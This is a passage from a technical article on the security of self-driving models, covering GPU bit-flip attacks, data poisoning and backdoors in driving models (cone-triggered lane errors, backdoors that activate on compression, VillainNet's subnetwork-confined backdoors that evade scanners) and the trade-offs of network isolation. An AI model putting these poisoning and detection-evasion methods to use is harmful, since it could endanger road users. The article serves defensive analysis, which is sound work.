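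A year later, this protection was no longer enough on at least one of these cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction off, so many that some blocks contained two or three wrong bits. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. They also used multiple flips to take control of the whole computer. They found no flips on the newer cards they tested or on those with certain other types of memory.

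### Whether a vehicle meets the conditions

All three Rowhammer attacks require the attacker's program to run on the same machine as the model. Data centres that rent out processors normally run customers' programs on shared machines, but a car's driving computer is not open to outside customers. In a network-isolated vehicle, the program would have to arrive through a workshop tool, a USB stick or software installed before delivery. An attacker who gets that far with full privileges can change the weights directly, without Rowhammer.

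A Rowhammer attack makes more sense where one computer runs both the driving software and less trusted programs, such as passenger apps. Software barriers are supposed to keep an app from accessing the model, but Rowhammer could bypass them. Vehicle designs that combine many functions in one central computer make this arrangement more likely. But none of these papers tested an automotive computer, and results differ so much between memory types that figures for a workstation card are little help in predicting how vulnerable a car would be.

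In a moving vehicle, the computer crashes in *GPUThor* could be more serious than wrong answers. If the driving computer stops, a backup must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A corrupted model that keeps running could be harder to notice, although if it were guessing at random, its output would probably contradict the other sensors almost immediately. A few bit flips that affect only one kind of object would be more dangerous, but these experiments were designed to reduce overall accuracy.

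### Protections and their costs

Secure boot remains useful because an attacker needs hardware and time to defeat it. A designer can strengthen it by repeating the check at unpredictable moments and adding circuits that detect an abnormal voltage. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault gets past one check in 1 of 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes 10 seconds. The attacker then needs about three hours on average. Defeating two independent checks in the same start would take about a million attempts, or 116 days. The benefit would be smaller if one fault affected both checks in the same way. The main drawback is that these protections must be built into the chip, so cars already on the road cannot get them through an update.

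Encrypting the weights protects a model in storage, and encryption kept part of the Autopilot computer's data from the Berlin team. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key must be somewhere in the vehicle. The attack on the infotainment computer gave access to its encrypted storage. Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from recovering the weights through electromagnetic measurements taken while the model is running.

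Horvath and colleagues suggest countering those measurements with metal shielding, added noise, and processing the multiplications in a random order. Another method, masking, splits each value into random parts so that no single step reveals it. They warn that masking slows the calculation, a serious drawback for a car that has to interpret dozens of images per second. Nvidia advised preventing physical access, which a car maker can hardly do once it has sold the car.

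Lin and colleagues found that error correction took up 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It also corrects accidental errors, which is a good reason to have it in a car even without the threat of attack. Used alone, it is incomplete protection, according to Nvidia's guidance of August 2026, relayed by OSG (2026), a network for shared research computing. Stronger codes can handle more wrong bits but need more memory and bandwidth. The computer can also count corrected errors and treat a sudden rise as a sign of attack. An isolated vehicle would have to act on that warning by itself or store it for the next workshop visit.

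Integrity checks at run time look for altered weights directly. The software calculates a short fingerprint of the weights and compares it with one the maker has signed. For a model of size $M$ and a memory that delivers $B$ bytes per second, a check every $T$ seconds uses a share of the memory's capacity equal to

$$\frac{M}{B\,T}.$$

If the weights take up 1 gigabyte and the computer can read 100 gigabytes per second, checking them before each of 30 images per second would use 30% of that capacity. Checking once a second would use 1%, but the car might drive on a damaged model for up to a second, or almost 14 metres at 50 km/h. The check has to run on a separate, protected processor, because an attacker who controls the main one could switch it off. The check cannot detect changes made to the weights before the maker signed them.

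Giving each car its own keys limits how much a break-in to one car exposes the others. The key that the Berlin team extracted identifies a single computer, so it should not let them impersonate another car or decrypt its storage. A copied model is just as valuable, though, because the decrypted weights are the same across the fleet. A maker could give each car a slightly different model, but would then have to test every version. Separate keys also complicate repairs, since a workshop that fits a used computer needs the maker's help to register it with the car.

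Stronger protections also keep out people with legitimate reasons to read a car's data. In CCC's summary, the Berlin researchers argued that the protections Tesla uses to guard its models against competitors also prevent outsiders from reading camera recordings that could help explain a crash. In the lawsuit over the Tesla crash, the plaintiffs had to rely on a hacker for access to crash records. A maker could give investigators a separate, authorised way to read these records without exposing the models.

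## Tampering before the vehicle is isolated

Signature checks and isolation don't protect a vehicle from a model that someone corrupted before the maker signed it. An attacker can tamper at any time from when a company collects its first training images until the vehicle's final service.

| Step | Who could alter the model or its data | What can reach the isolated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who supplies recordings or can change a public dataset | Behaviour learned from the altered examples |
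| Labelling | An outside labelling company or one of its workers | Wrong answers tied to a particular object |
| Training | An employee, an intruder on the training servers, the supplier of a ready-made model | A backdoor in the weights |
| Compression | The supplier of the full-size model | A backdoor that works only in the compressed model |
| Installation | Factory staff, the supplier of the driving computer, anyone with the signing key | Altered weights or software |
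| Service updates | A workshop, the owner, an intruder on the computer that prepares the update | Altered weights, maps or calibration data |

Few companies carry out all these steps themselves. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a multi-year backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and ready-made models it uses.

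### What a poisoned model learns

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the labelled examples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds examples that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label he wants. If $\tau(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y^{*}$ is the attacker's label and $r$ is the share of examples with the trigger, training then solves

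$$\min_\theta\;(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+r\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(\tau(x)),y^{*})\big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The two terms hardly conflict, because ordinary images do not contain the trigger and a large network can learn both tasks, so a small $r$ can be enough. An attacker who runs the training can also set the balance between the terms directly.

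Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, define a successful backdoor by two conditions:

$$P\big[f_\theta(x)=y\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon_c\quad\text{and}\quad P\big[f_\theta(\tau(x))=y^{*}\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon_a ,$$

where both error rates are typically below 5%. A developer's normal tests measure only the first condition. Suppose a model classifies 96% of ordinary signs correctly but reads 99% of signs with a small yellow square as "speed limit". If none of the test images contains a yellow square, the model scores 96%, the same as an honest one.

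### A command through the lens

An attacker who has already corrupted a vehicle's model can switch on the hidden behaviour without a data link by putting the right object in front of the camera. An adversarial patch has to exploit a mistake that the model happens to make, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the object first and trains the model to respond to it. The object can look completely ordinary, but the attacker needs access to the model or its data long before the drive.

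*BadNets* (2017) introduced this threat and included a test on a traffic-sign detector. Later researchers have used less obvious triggers. In *BadDreamer* (2026), the trigger is a delivery rider dressed in yellow, and the target is a model that predicts the next frames of a video for the planner. In the poisoned clips, the rider appears in the frames the model receives but not in those it has to predict, so the model learns to predict a clear road. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of other vehicles as the trigger and tests the attack on five driving programs.

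A cone or sticker affects every vehicle with the corrupted model until someone removes it. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) let the attacker choose when to activate the trigger by using ink that is invisible until ultraviolet light makes it glow. They took 104 photographs of treated signs with a phone from 5 metres away. The trigger worked at least 94% of the time on two object detectors and two vision-language models. Beyond 20 metres, its success rate fell sharply. A car at 35 mph needs about that distance to stop, even with firm braking, so it might already have registered a real stop sign before the trigger could hide it. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full control of training, and they did not test a vehicle.

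### Two traffic cones and a wrong turn

The best evidence that such a trigger can affect steering comes from *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumes a less powerful attacker, a dishonest labelling company that can alter a few images but does not know which kind of model its customer will train.

The trigger was a pair of traffic cones close together near the lane boundary, one upright and one lying on its side. The researchers found no such arrangement in the common driving datasets they inspected. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and changed the labels so that the lane appeared to bend the wrong way. They trained four lane-detection models of different designs and measured the average angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel over 50 images.

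| Model | Honest model, cones in view | Poisoned model, no cones | Cones in view, 20 poisoned images | Cones in view, 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Poisoning twenty images, only 0.6% of the training set, produced most of the effect. The cones barely changed the output of the unpoisoned models, so the error came from the poisoning rather than from an unusual obstacle. However, the angles describe lanes in the camera image, so a car would not necessarily turn by the same amount.

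A customer who checks the labels could notice a lane that bends the wrong way. Han and colleagues therefore devised a version in which the altered images look normal, contain no visible cones and have correct labels. Developers usually shrink images before training, and these were built to turn into different images when shrunk, with the cones and a lane that no longer matched the label. Models trained on them made errors of 21° to 35°. To notice the change, a reviewer would have to look at the shrunken images, which developers rarely do because the training software shrinks them automatically.

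The team also ran poisoned models on a Baidu Apollo test vehicle and on a small unmanned vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit trees beside the road. The researchers do not report how many attempts they made, so the test shows that the backdoor can affect the steering but not how reliably it does so. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for relying on static scenes with fixed viewpoints, a serious limitation when the car is moving. A rule that compares the predicted lane with the planned route, like the one that stopped the steering patches in CARLA, might also have prevented the crash.

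### Backdoors that appear after compression

A trained model is often too large for a car's computer, so developers compress it, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. The software rounds the original weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size $s$:

$$\hat w=s\cdot\text{round}(w/s).$$

Rounding weights to the nearest 0.1 turns 0.149 into 0.1 and 0.151 into 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1. An attacker who supplies the full-size model can place many weights just above or below such rounding thresholds, so that the combined rounding errors activate a backdoor.

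*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) tested a backdoor designed to activate on compression, using small images in ten categories. Before compression, the trigger produced the attacker's label in 9% to 29% of cases, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. After compression to 4 bits per weight, it did so in 96% to 100% of cases. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the standard tools for converting models for mobile devices activated a dormant backdoor at their default settings. The attack can work even if the developer is honest and the tool has not been tampered with. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) describes how such a model could pass an inspection, enter a public collection and become dangerous only when a customer compresses it.

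Existing scanners seem to be poor at finding backdoors in compressed models, which limits the obvious remedy of inspecting the model after compression. Pandey and Ye tested five scanners on ordinary backdoors, which are active both before and after compression. The scanners found 20% of the backdoors in full-size models and none in the 8-bit versions, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, one scanner again found the backdoor in a traffic-sign model but missed it in a model for everyday objects.

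That result is odd, since 4-bit rounding is coarser and should hide more. The researchers only simulated the 4-bit format, using ordinary arithmetic, so part of the failure at 8 bits may come from how the scanners interact with real compressed models. They also tested only one kind of trigger. Until better scanners exist, a developer should probably examine both versions, because a backdoor hidden in one may be detectable in the other.

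### VillainNet

A SuperNet is a neural network with a single set of weights that contains many smaller subnetworks, up to about $10^{19}$ in one common design. The vehicle's computer can switch between them as conditions change. For example, a car could use a large, slow subnetwork in a storm, when it drives slowly and visibility is poor, and a small, fast one in clear weather. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours of graphics-processor time, so organisations often share trained ones, which an attacker could tamper with before they are installed in a vehicle.

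*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) presented a method of confining a backdoor to one subnetwork, which is difficult because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers trained a single subnetwork on poisoned images, the backdoor spread to many others, and a tester could have found it in almost any of the larger ones.

Their method trains two subnetworks in each step. The target $s^{*}$ learns to give the attacker's label when it receives an image with the trigger. Another subnetwork $s$, chosen at random, receives the same image and learns to give the correct label $y$. The combined loss is

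$$p\,L\big(f_{s^{*}}(\tau(x)),\,y^{*}\big)+\delta(s^{*},s)\,L\big(f_{s}(\tau(x)),\,y\big).$$

The constant $p$ sets the importance of the backdoor, and $\delta$ measures how different the two subnetworks are, from 0 for identical to 1 for the greatest possible difference. Training corrects the second subnetwork strongly if $\delta$ is 0.9 but hardly at all if $\delta$ is 0.05, in which case the backdoor may spread to it. This spread can help an attacker who knows roughly how large a subnetwork a car will select in a storm but cannot predict exactly which one.

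Oygenblik and colleagues put the success rate at about 99%, but it varied with the target. On German traffic signs, the six subnetworks they attacked in one SuperNet gave the attacker's answer 75% to 99.3% of the time, while those they attacked in another did so 94.7% to 99.6% of the time. Accuracy on clean signs stayed around 95%. The non-target subnetworks they checked in these tests rarely responded to the trigger, but in one test on everyday images the backdoor worked 72% of the time in a non-target subnetwork.

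The 66-fold increase in detection work was calculated from samples. The researchers tested 1,000 random subnetworks for each of 12 versions of the attack and counted those that responded unusually strongly to the trigger. If a share $q$ of subnetworks responds this way, a tester has to examine $1/q$ subnetworks on average to find one. In the most difficult case, 4 in 1,000 responded, so a tester would have to examine 250. The average over the 12 versions was 66, compared with 1 for conventional poisoning. A few difficult cases raise this average, and for half the versions the figure was below 30.

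The estimate of 66 samples could be too low or too high, depending on the tester. The researchers knew the trigger, whereas a real tester would have to discover it in each subnetwork with a scanner that might fail. The tester would also need about three times as many samples to be 95% sure of including an affected subnetwork. But a car maker could limit the car to perhaps 20 subnetworks and test every one instead of sampling at random.

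According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, the attack gives hackers control of a car, which they could then threaten to crash with passengers inside. The experiments do not support this. Oygenblik and colleagues tested image classifiers on two public datasets, using a coloured square as the trigger, and did not test a vehicle or a production system. Making a car misread a sign also falls far short of taking full control of it. Georgia Tech also says the necessary checks are not feasible, but if each scan took an hour, 66 scans would take less than three days on one processor.

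The results appear sound. Oygenblik reports in *villainnet presented at ccs 25* that the conference's reviewers gave the code their badge for reproducible results.

### USB sticks, workshop tools and maps

An isolated vehicle still needs software fixes, new maps and calibration after a repair. Someone has to deliver these on a USB stick, a memory card, a workshop tool or a replacement computer. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler mailed USB sticks with the repaired software to owners of recalled Jeeps and other models. Critics pointed out that a criminal could mail similar sticks to owners, who would have learned to plug them in.

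Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an attack across such a gap. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet spread through USB sticks and local networks until it reached the Windows computers that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings.

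A workshop tool can carry an attack into cars that have no network connection, because it usually goes online to download updates and a mechanic then connects it to one car after another. For a robotaxi fleet, a single depot computer might load maps into hundreds of vehicles every night. An attacker who controls that computer can reach the whole fleet without a radio link to any car, but must wait for the next load and receives no data until a car returns. Stuxnet's makers also could not control it from outside, so they built in its instructions and programmed it to act only on the right equipment. A backdoor in a driving model can likewise stay inactive until its trigger appears.

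Maps should have the same protection as software, even though they contain no executable code. If someone deletes a stop sign from the map, the car can no longer use the map to correct a missed detection of that sign. A false lane boundary could mislead the planner directly.

Service access also lets an attacker add a backdoor to a finished model. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this by replacing a very narrow part of the target model with an equally narrow network trained to respond only to the trigger. The attacker does not have to retrain the target model but must be able to write to its stored weights.

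### Signatures and supplier checks

Checking the weights against the maker's signature can stop that replacement, and the same check can cover maps, calibration data and workshop software. The car also needs to record the newest version it has installed. Otherwise, someone could load an old model with a known weakness, because its signature remains valid.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is clean. If a labelling company poisons 20 images, the maker will train on them, see normal test results and sign the backdoored model. Attackers can also sign files with stolen keys. Parts of Stuxnet had valid signatures made with keys taken from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

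Signing the data at every stage is still worthwhile. If the collector signs the images and the labelling company signs the labels, nobody can alter them later without detection. When the maker finds a backdoor, it can trace which supplier handled the bad examples and which other models were trained on them.

A maker can also have a second company relabel a random sample. If it relabels a share $q$ of the images and $k$ of them have false labels, the chance that the sample includes at least one of these is

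$$1-(1-q)^k .$$

A random 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one false label if there are 20, and a more than 99% chance if there are 100. Sampling is therefore less likely to expose an attacker who needs few examples. Checking full-size images also misses those whose labels look correct until the software shrinks them, so reviewers should receive the images in the form the model will receive.

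### Searching and retraining the finished model

Backdoor scanning needs no access to the training data, so a car maker can use it on a model it has bought. Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches that the TrojAI programme compared, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but Reese and colleagues found it much less effective on large models.

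Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer $k$, the scanner searches for the smallest pattern $\delta$, placed in an area $m$, that makes the model give this answer for every image:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\|m\odot\delta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta\big)=k .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. If most answers require a change of about 100 pixels and "speed limit" needs only 15, the model may contain a shortcut to that answer. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it takes far more computing power.

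Trigger inversion also assumes that the model chooses from a limited list of answers, so Han and colleagues could not apply the standard version to lane detection, where the output is a set of lines. Some TrojAI teams adapted trigger inversion to object detectors, but moving any method to a new kind of model took considerable work. A positive result can be ambiguous, since models that nobody has tampered with sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that behave much like backdoors. This ambiguity matters little for safety, because an attacker could exploit either.

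A maker that finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it. Han and colleagues tried deleting the neurons that were least active on clean images and then training the model further. Removing a few left the backdoor intact, and removing more also damaged normal lane detection. Specialised repairs exist for backdoors that compression activates, including the method in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem in general. Discarding the model and training a new one is safer.

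The new model also needs independent data. The same poisoned images corrupted all four of Han's lane detectors, so changing the architecture would not have helped. Collecting and labelling a second dataset is expensive, but a maker could do this only for a smaller model that checks the main one for a few dangerous errors. If each model had a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and the two were independent, the chance that both contained one would be 0.01%. It would be higher if the same company had labelled both datasets.

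## What driving systems use a connection for, and what isolation costs

A manufacturer that retrains a corrupted driving model must then install the new version in every car that has the old one. It can update connected cars by radio within days, but a network-isolated car keeps the old version until someone connects it to a workshop tool or a depot computer. Isolation also cuts a driverless car off from the people who help it in unusual situations and from several sources of information. How much this matters depends mostly on whether the car needs the connection while driving.

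| Use of the connection | When driving needs it | What a strictly isolated vehicle does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Occasionally, at unpredictable moments | Decides alone or stops |
| Over-the-air updates | Occasionally, and they can wait until the car is parked | Waits for a workshop or depot |
| Map changes | Occasionally, soon after a road has changed | Relies on its sensors where the map is out of date |
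| Fleet data for retraining | Not at all | Stores recordings until someone collects them |
| Incident reporting | Not at all, though a stranded car may need help | Stores the record; a passenger has to phone |
| Messages from other vehicles and roads | Continuously, if the software relies on them | Uses only its own sensors |

### Help, updates and data

Remote assistance is the use most likely to matter in the middle of a trip. When a Waymo car's software cannot decide how to proceed, it contacts a remote team, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The remote worker can send a signal about the safest action but does not take control of the car, which then typically continues. Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC) gives two examples of such help in *Automated vehicle safety reforms*: plotting a route around an obstacle and confirming a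 route the system has suggested. The French transport ministry's longer list of remote tasks (DGITM, 2024) includes monitoring the vehicle's condition and communicating with emergency services and the police.

A request may need the connection only briefly, but nobody can predict when. If the car is isolated, a human driver can deal with the problem that prompted the request, but a car without a driver has to solve it on board or stop.

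Updates and map changes can usually wait until the end of a trip. The cost of an old map grows with its age, because each week adds more places where the road no longer matches it. If a share $r$ of a city's intersections changes each week, a car that passes $n$ intersections a day with a map $t$ weeks old will encounter about

$$n\,r\,t$$

changed intersections a day. With 200 intersections a day and 1 in 1,000 changing each week, both invented figures, a car with a four-week-old map passes an average of 0.8 changed intersections a day, or about four every five days. At each one, the perception software has to detect the change without help from the map, and an attacker who has altered a sign there has one less source of information to contradict him.

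A car can drive without sending recordings back for retraining, but future versions of its model depend on them. Even connected cars can send only a small selection of their recordings. The 8-megapixel camera in the earlier example produces about 1.3 terabytes of uncompressed images per hour, so a cable at a depot suits bulk collection better than a mobile network. Isolation therefore hinders a robotaxi company little, but it makes collection harder for a maker of private cars, because those cars seldom visit a place where anyone could copy their recordings.

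Vehicles can also record incidents without a connection. China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024 requires cars with automated driving to store data on board about incidents and the system's operation. The connection determines how soon someone reads that data. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that the continuous monitoring and prompt reporting in new United Nations rules make reliable connections critical. ERTICO promotes connected transport, so it has an interest in that conclusion. An operator could instead collect much of the same data each night.

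Messages exchanged with other vehicles and roadside equipment, known as V2X, are the only use of a connection that has little value unless it is continuous. A car that transmits its position, speed and braking several times a second can warn others that cannot see it, such as those around a corner. But a driving system cannot depend on these messages while many cars do not send them. China is preparing a national standard for safety warnings sent directly between vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its author compiled with the help of language models, notes that the standard would be a recommendation and would not require makers to install the equipment.

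### San Francisco: a queue of requests

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, and many of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

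At first, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their connection. Axios reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks. Without coverage, the cars could not have reached the operations centre.

Waymo gave a different explanation on 23 December in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the late answers contributed to congestion.

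A bystander cannot tell a backlog from a loss of coverage, because in both cases the car waits for an answer. A second mobile network would help a car with no coverage but would not shorten the queue at the operations centre. Shortening the queue would take more staff or fewer requests, neither of which would help a car whose request never arrived.

A small shortage of staff can produce long delays. If requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute and the staff can answer $\mu$ per minute, with $\lambda$ greater than $\mu$, then a request that arrives $t$ minutes after the surge begins has to wait about

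$$W(t)=\frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

minutes. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute, so $\mu=40$, and the cars send 50. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person. At 39 requests a minute, no such queue would build up.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue can make delays even longer than this. In images of the blackout, he saw some robotaxis blocking others. Staff would then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. Before Waymo published its account, he had considered an overloaded queue as one of three possible causes, along with a lost wireless connection and remote advice that the cars' own software had rejected as unsafe.

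Waymo's account supports the queue as the explanation, though the company was describing its own failure and did not mention mobile coverage. Some cars may also have lost their connection, but Waymo wrote that it had directed its fleet to pull over and park, which it could have done only for cars it could still reach. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the 7,000 crossings because Waymo did not state how many cars got stuck or how many crossings needed a person's approval.

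The blackout shows a problem with Waymo's 2017 idea that a car can stay offline and connect only when it needs to, because a whole fleet may need to connect in the same hour during an emergency. The cars already carried the rule for dark signals, and Waymo explained that it had added human confirmation as a precaution during its early deployment. A strictly isolated car would have had to rely on the rule alone, which would have avoided the queue but left no person to check the cases in which the software was least certain.

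Waymo addressed this by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, but the information has to come from outside the car. An isolated car could perhaps infer a power cut from several dark signals in a row, but it would hesitate somewhat at the first few.

### Wuhan: at least 100 cars stop

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating the cause, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

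One passenger told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the door but stayed inside because of the traffic. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reported that another passenger instead saw an on-screen message about a driving system malfunction, which said staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out.

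Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars had stopped at once, the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system than a fault in the driving software. His inference is reasonable, but a defective update or a fault in a shared map could have the same effect.

ifeng's July column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states more definitely that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were, but it gives no source. Police named only a system failure, and neither of the in-car messages is a technical finding. A lost link is therefore the most plausible explanation, but it has not been established.

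If this explanation is correct, the cars had working cameras, lidar, steering and brakes, and stopped because of a rule about the connection. The rule made sense for a single car whose operator wants to supervise it, but it turned one fault in a central system into obstacles across the city. Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over instead of stopping in a traffic lane. A car designed to work in isolation would need that ability, because no one could help it remotely.

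The service was still suspended a hundred days later, according to the ifeng column, and most of the cars were under covers in remote car parks.

Both outages are relevant to what counts as a fully driverless car. A level 3 system needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 system does not need one within its permitted conditions. Smith argues that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps driving safely while waiting for remote help or reaches a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state meant for a vehicle that cannot continue. If it only pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 may describe it better. He has been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition.

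### How long a flaw stays on the road

Suppose a maker discovers that a certain sticker makes its sign model fail, and trains a better version. In an isolated fleet, workshops have to install it. If they reach a share $u$ of the remaining cars each week, the share of the fleet still exposed after $t$ weeks is

$$E(t)=(1-u)^t .$$

At 5% a week, half the cars still have the old model after

$$t=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95}\approx 13.5$$

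weeks, and the average car waits about 20 weeks. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every owner eventually comes. Recalls in the United States have generally fallen well short of that: official estimates over the years have mostly put the share of recalled cars that get their repair between about two thirds and three quarters. The table adds an invented fleet in which a quarter of owners never come, and one in which radio updates reach half of the remaining cars each week.

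| Weeks after release | Workshop, 5% of remaining cars a week | Workshop, but a quarter never come | Radio, half of remaining cars a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% exposed | 86% | 6% |
| 13 | 51% | 63% | Under 0.1% |
| 26 | 26% | 45% | Practically none |
| 52 | 7% | 30% | Practically none |

The delay also gives attackers time. If an attacker needs ten weeks to design a pattern against a copied model, about 60% of the first isolated fleet will still be running that version when the pattern is ready, compared with 0.1% of the fleet with radio updates. The delay matters less if the pattern also works on the new version, as adversarial patterns sometimes do. No update can make a model immune to all such patterns, so faster updates only shorten exposure to flaws the maker knows about.

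Isolation is a disadvantage mainly for private cars, because a robotaxi that returns to a depot every night can get a new model by cable within a day or two.

Isolation delays the discovery of an attack too. Suppose 5% of an isolated fleet visits a workshop in any given week, and the workshop copies each car's records and sends them to the maker. If an altered sign has affected 200 cars, about ten of them will come in during the first week, so evidence should reach the maker quickly. If it has affected only five cars, the chance that none of them comes in that week is

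$$0.95^5\approx 77\%.$$

Isolation is therefore more likely to hide a rare or targeted attack than a widespread one. Connected cars could report either kind on the day it happened, but only if their software recorded something unusual. When a model misses a stop sign and nothing else on board contradicts it, the software has nothing to report. Someone would have to find the error later, by searching the recordings or after a crash.

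### Attacks that a connection adds

A tampered model can spread over an update connection as fast as a repair. If an attacker obtained the maker's signing key and control of its update server, half of the radio-updated fleet in the table would have the bad version after one week and three quarters after two. In the fleet that depends on workshops, about 10% would have it after two weeks, which gives the maker more time to notice. Mistakes can spread the same way. In November 2023 Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, sent out an update with the wrong security certificates, and the infotainment screens in some of its cars stopped working.

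China's standard GB 44496-2024 requires vehicle makers to have a management system for software updates, including those sent by radio, and sets tests for the vehicle. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the standard applies from 1 July 2026 to vehicle types newly submitted for approval. Such rules make a mistake or a break-in at the maker less likely.

A connection also makes the maker's servers part of the car's attack surface. In 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues disclosed a flaw in a Kia web portal that let them locate, unlock and start many of the company's cars with little more than a licence plate number. The attack did not involve a driving model or require them to break into the car.

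False V2X messages are more like the sensor attacks, since they add nonexistent objects to the car's picture of the road. A common protection is to sign each message and attach a certificate, which stops someone with a home-made transmitter from posing as a car. This does not stop someone who removes a genuine unit from a car and feeds it false positions. Such a unit may also hold several valid certificates at once, because makers change them regularly to prevent tracking. The attacker could then imitate several vehicles, which might defeat a rule requiring two or three independent reports.

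The receiving car can compare a message with its own sensor readings. If the message describes a braking car 40 metres ahead and the lidar measures empty road there, the software should treat the message as suspect. The car cannot make this comparison around a blind corner, where messages are most useful. A cautious designer could let messages slow the car but never cause it to enter an intersection. False messages could then cause needless braking but could not send the car into cross traffic.

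Attackers can also exploit remote help. An attacker who controlled an operations centre could send bad advice, although a car that remains responsible for the driving can reject advice that its sensors contradict. A system that lets remote staff take over the driving would give an intruder far more control. Legislation that took effect in the Chinese city of Chongqing on 1 November 2026 expressly includes takeover of a vehicle by a safety officer through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

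If cars stop whenever they lose contact with the operator, an attacker could use radio interference near a busy road to stop every one of them within range, without breaking into any system. This denial-of-service attack on the connection would have an effect on traffic much like the one in Wuhan. A strictly isolated car is immune to it, and so is a connected car that can drive on, or at least pull over, without the link.

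### What the rules require when the link fails

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, covers level 3 and level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

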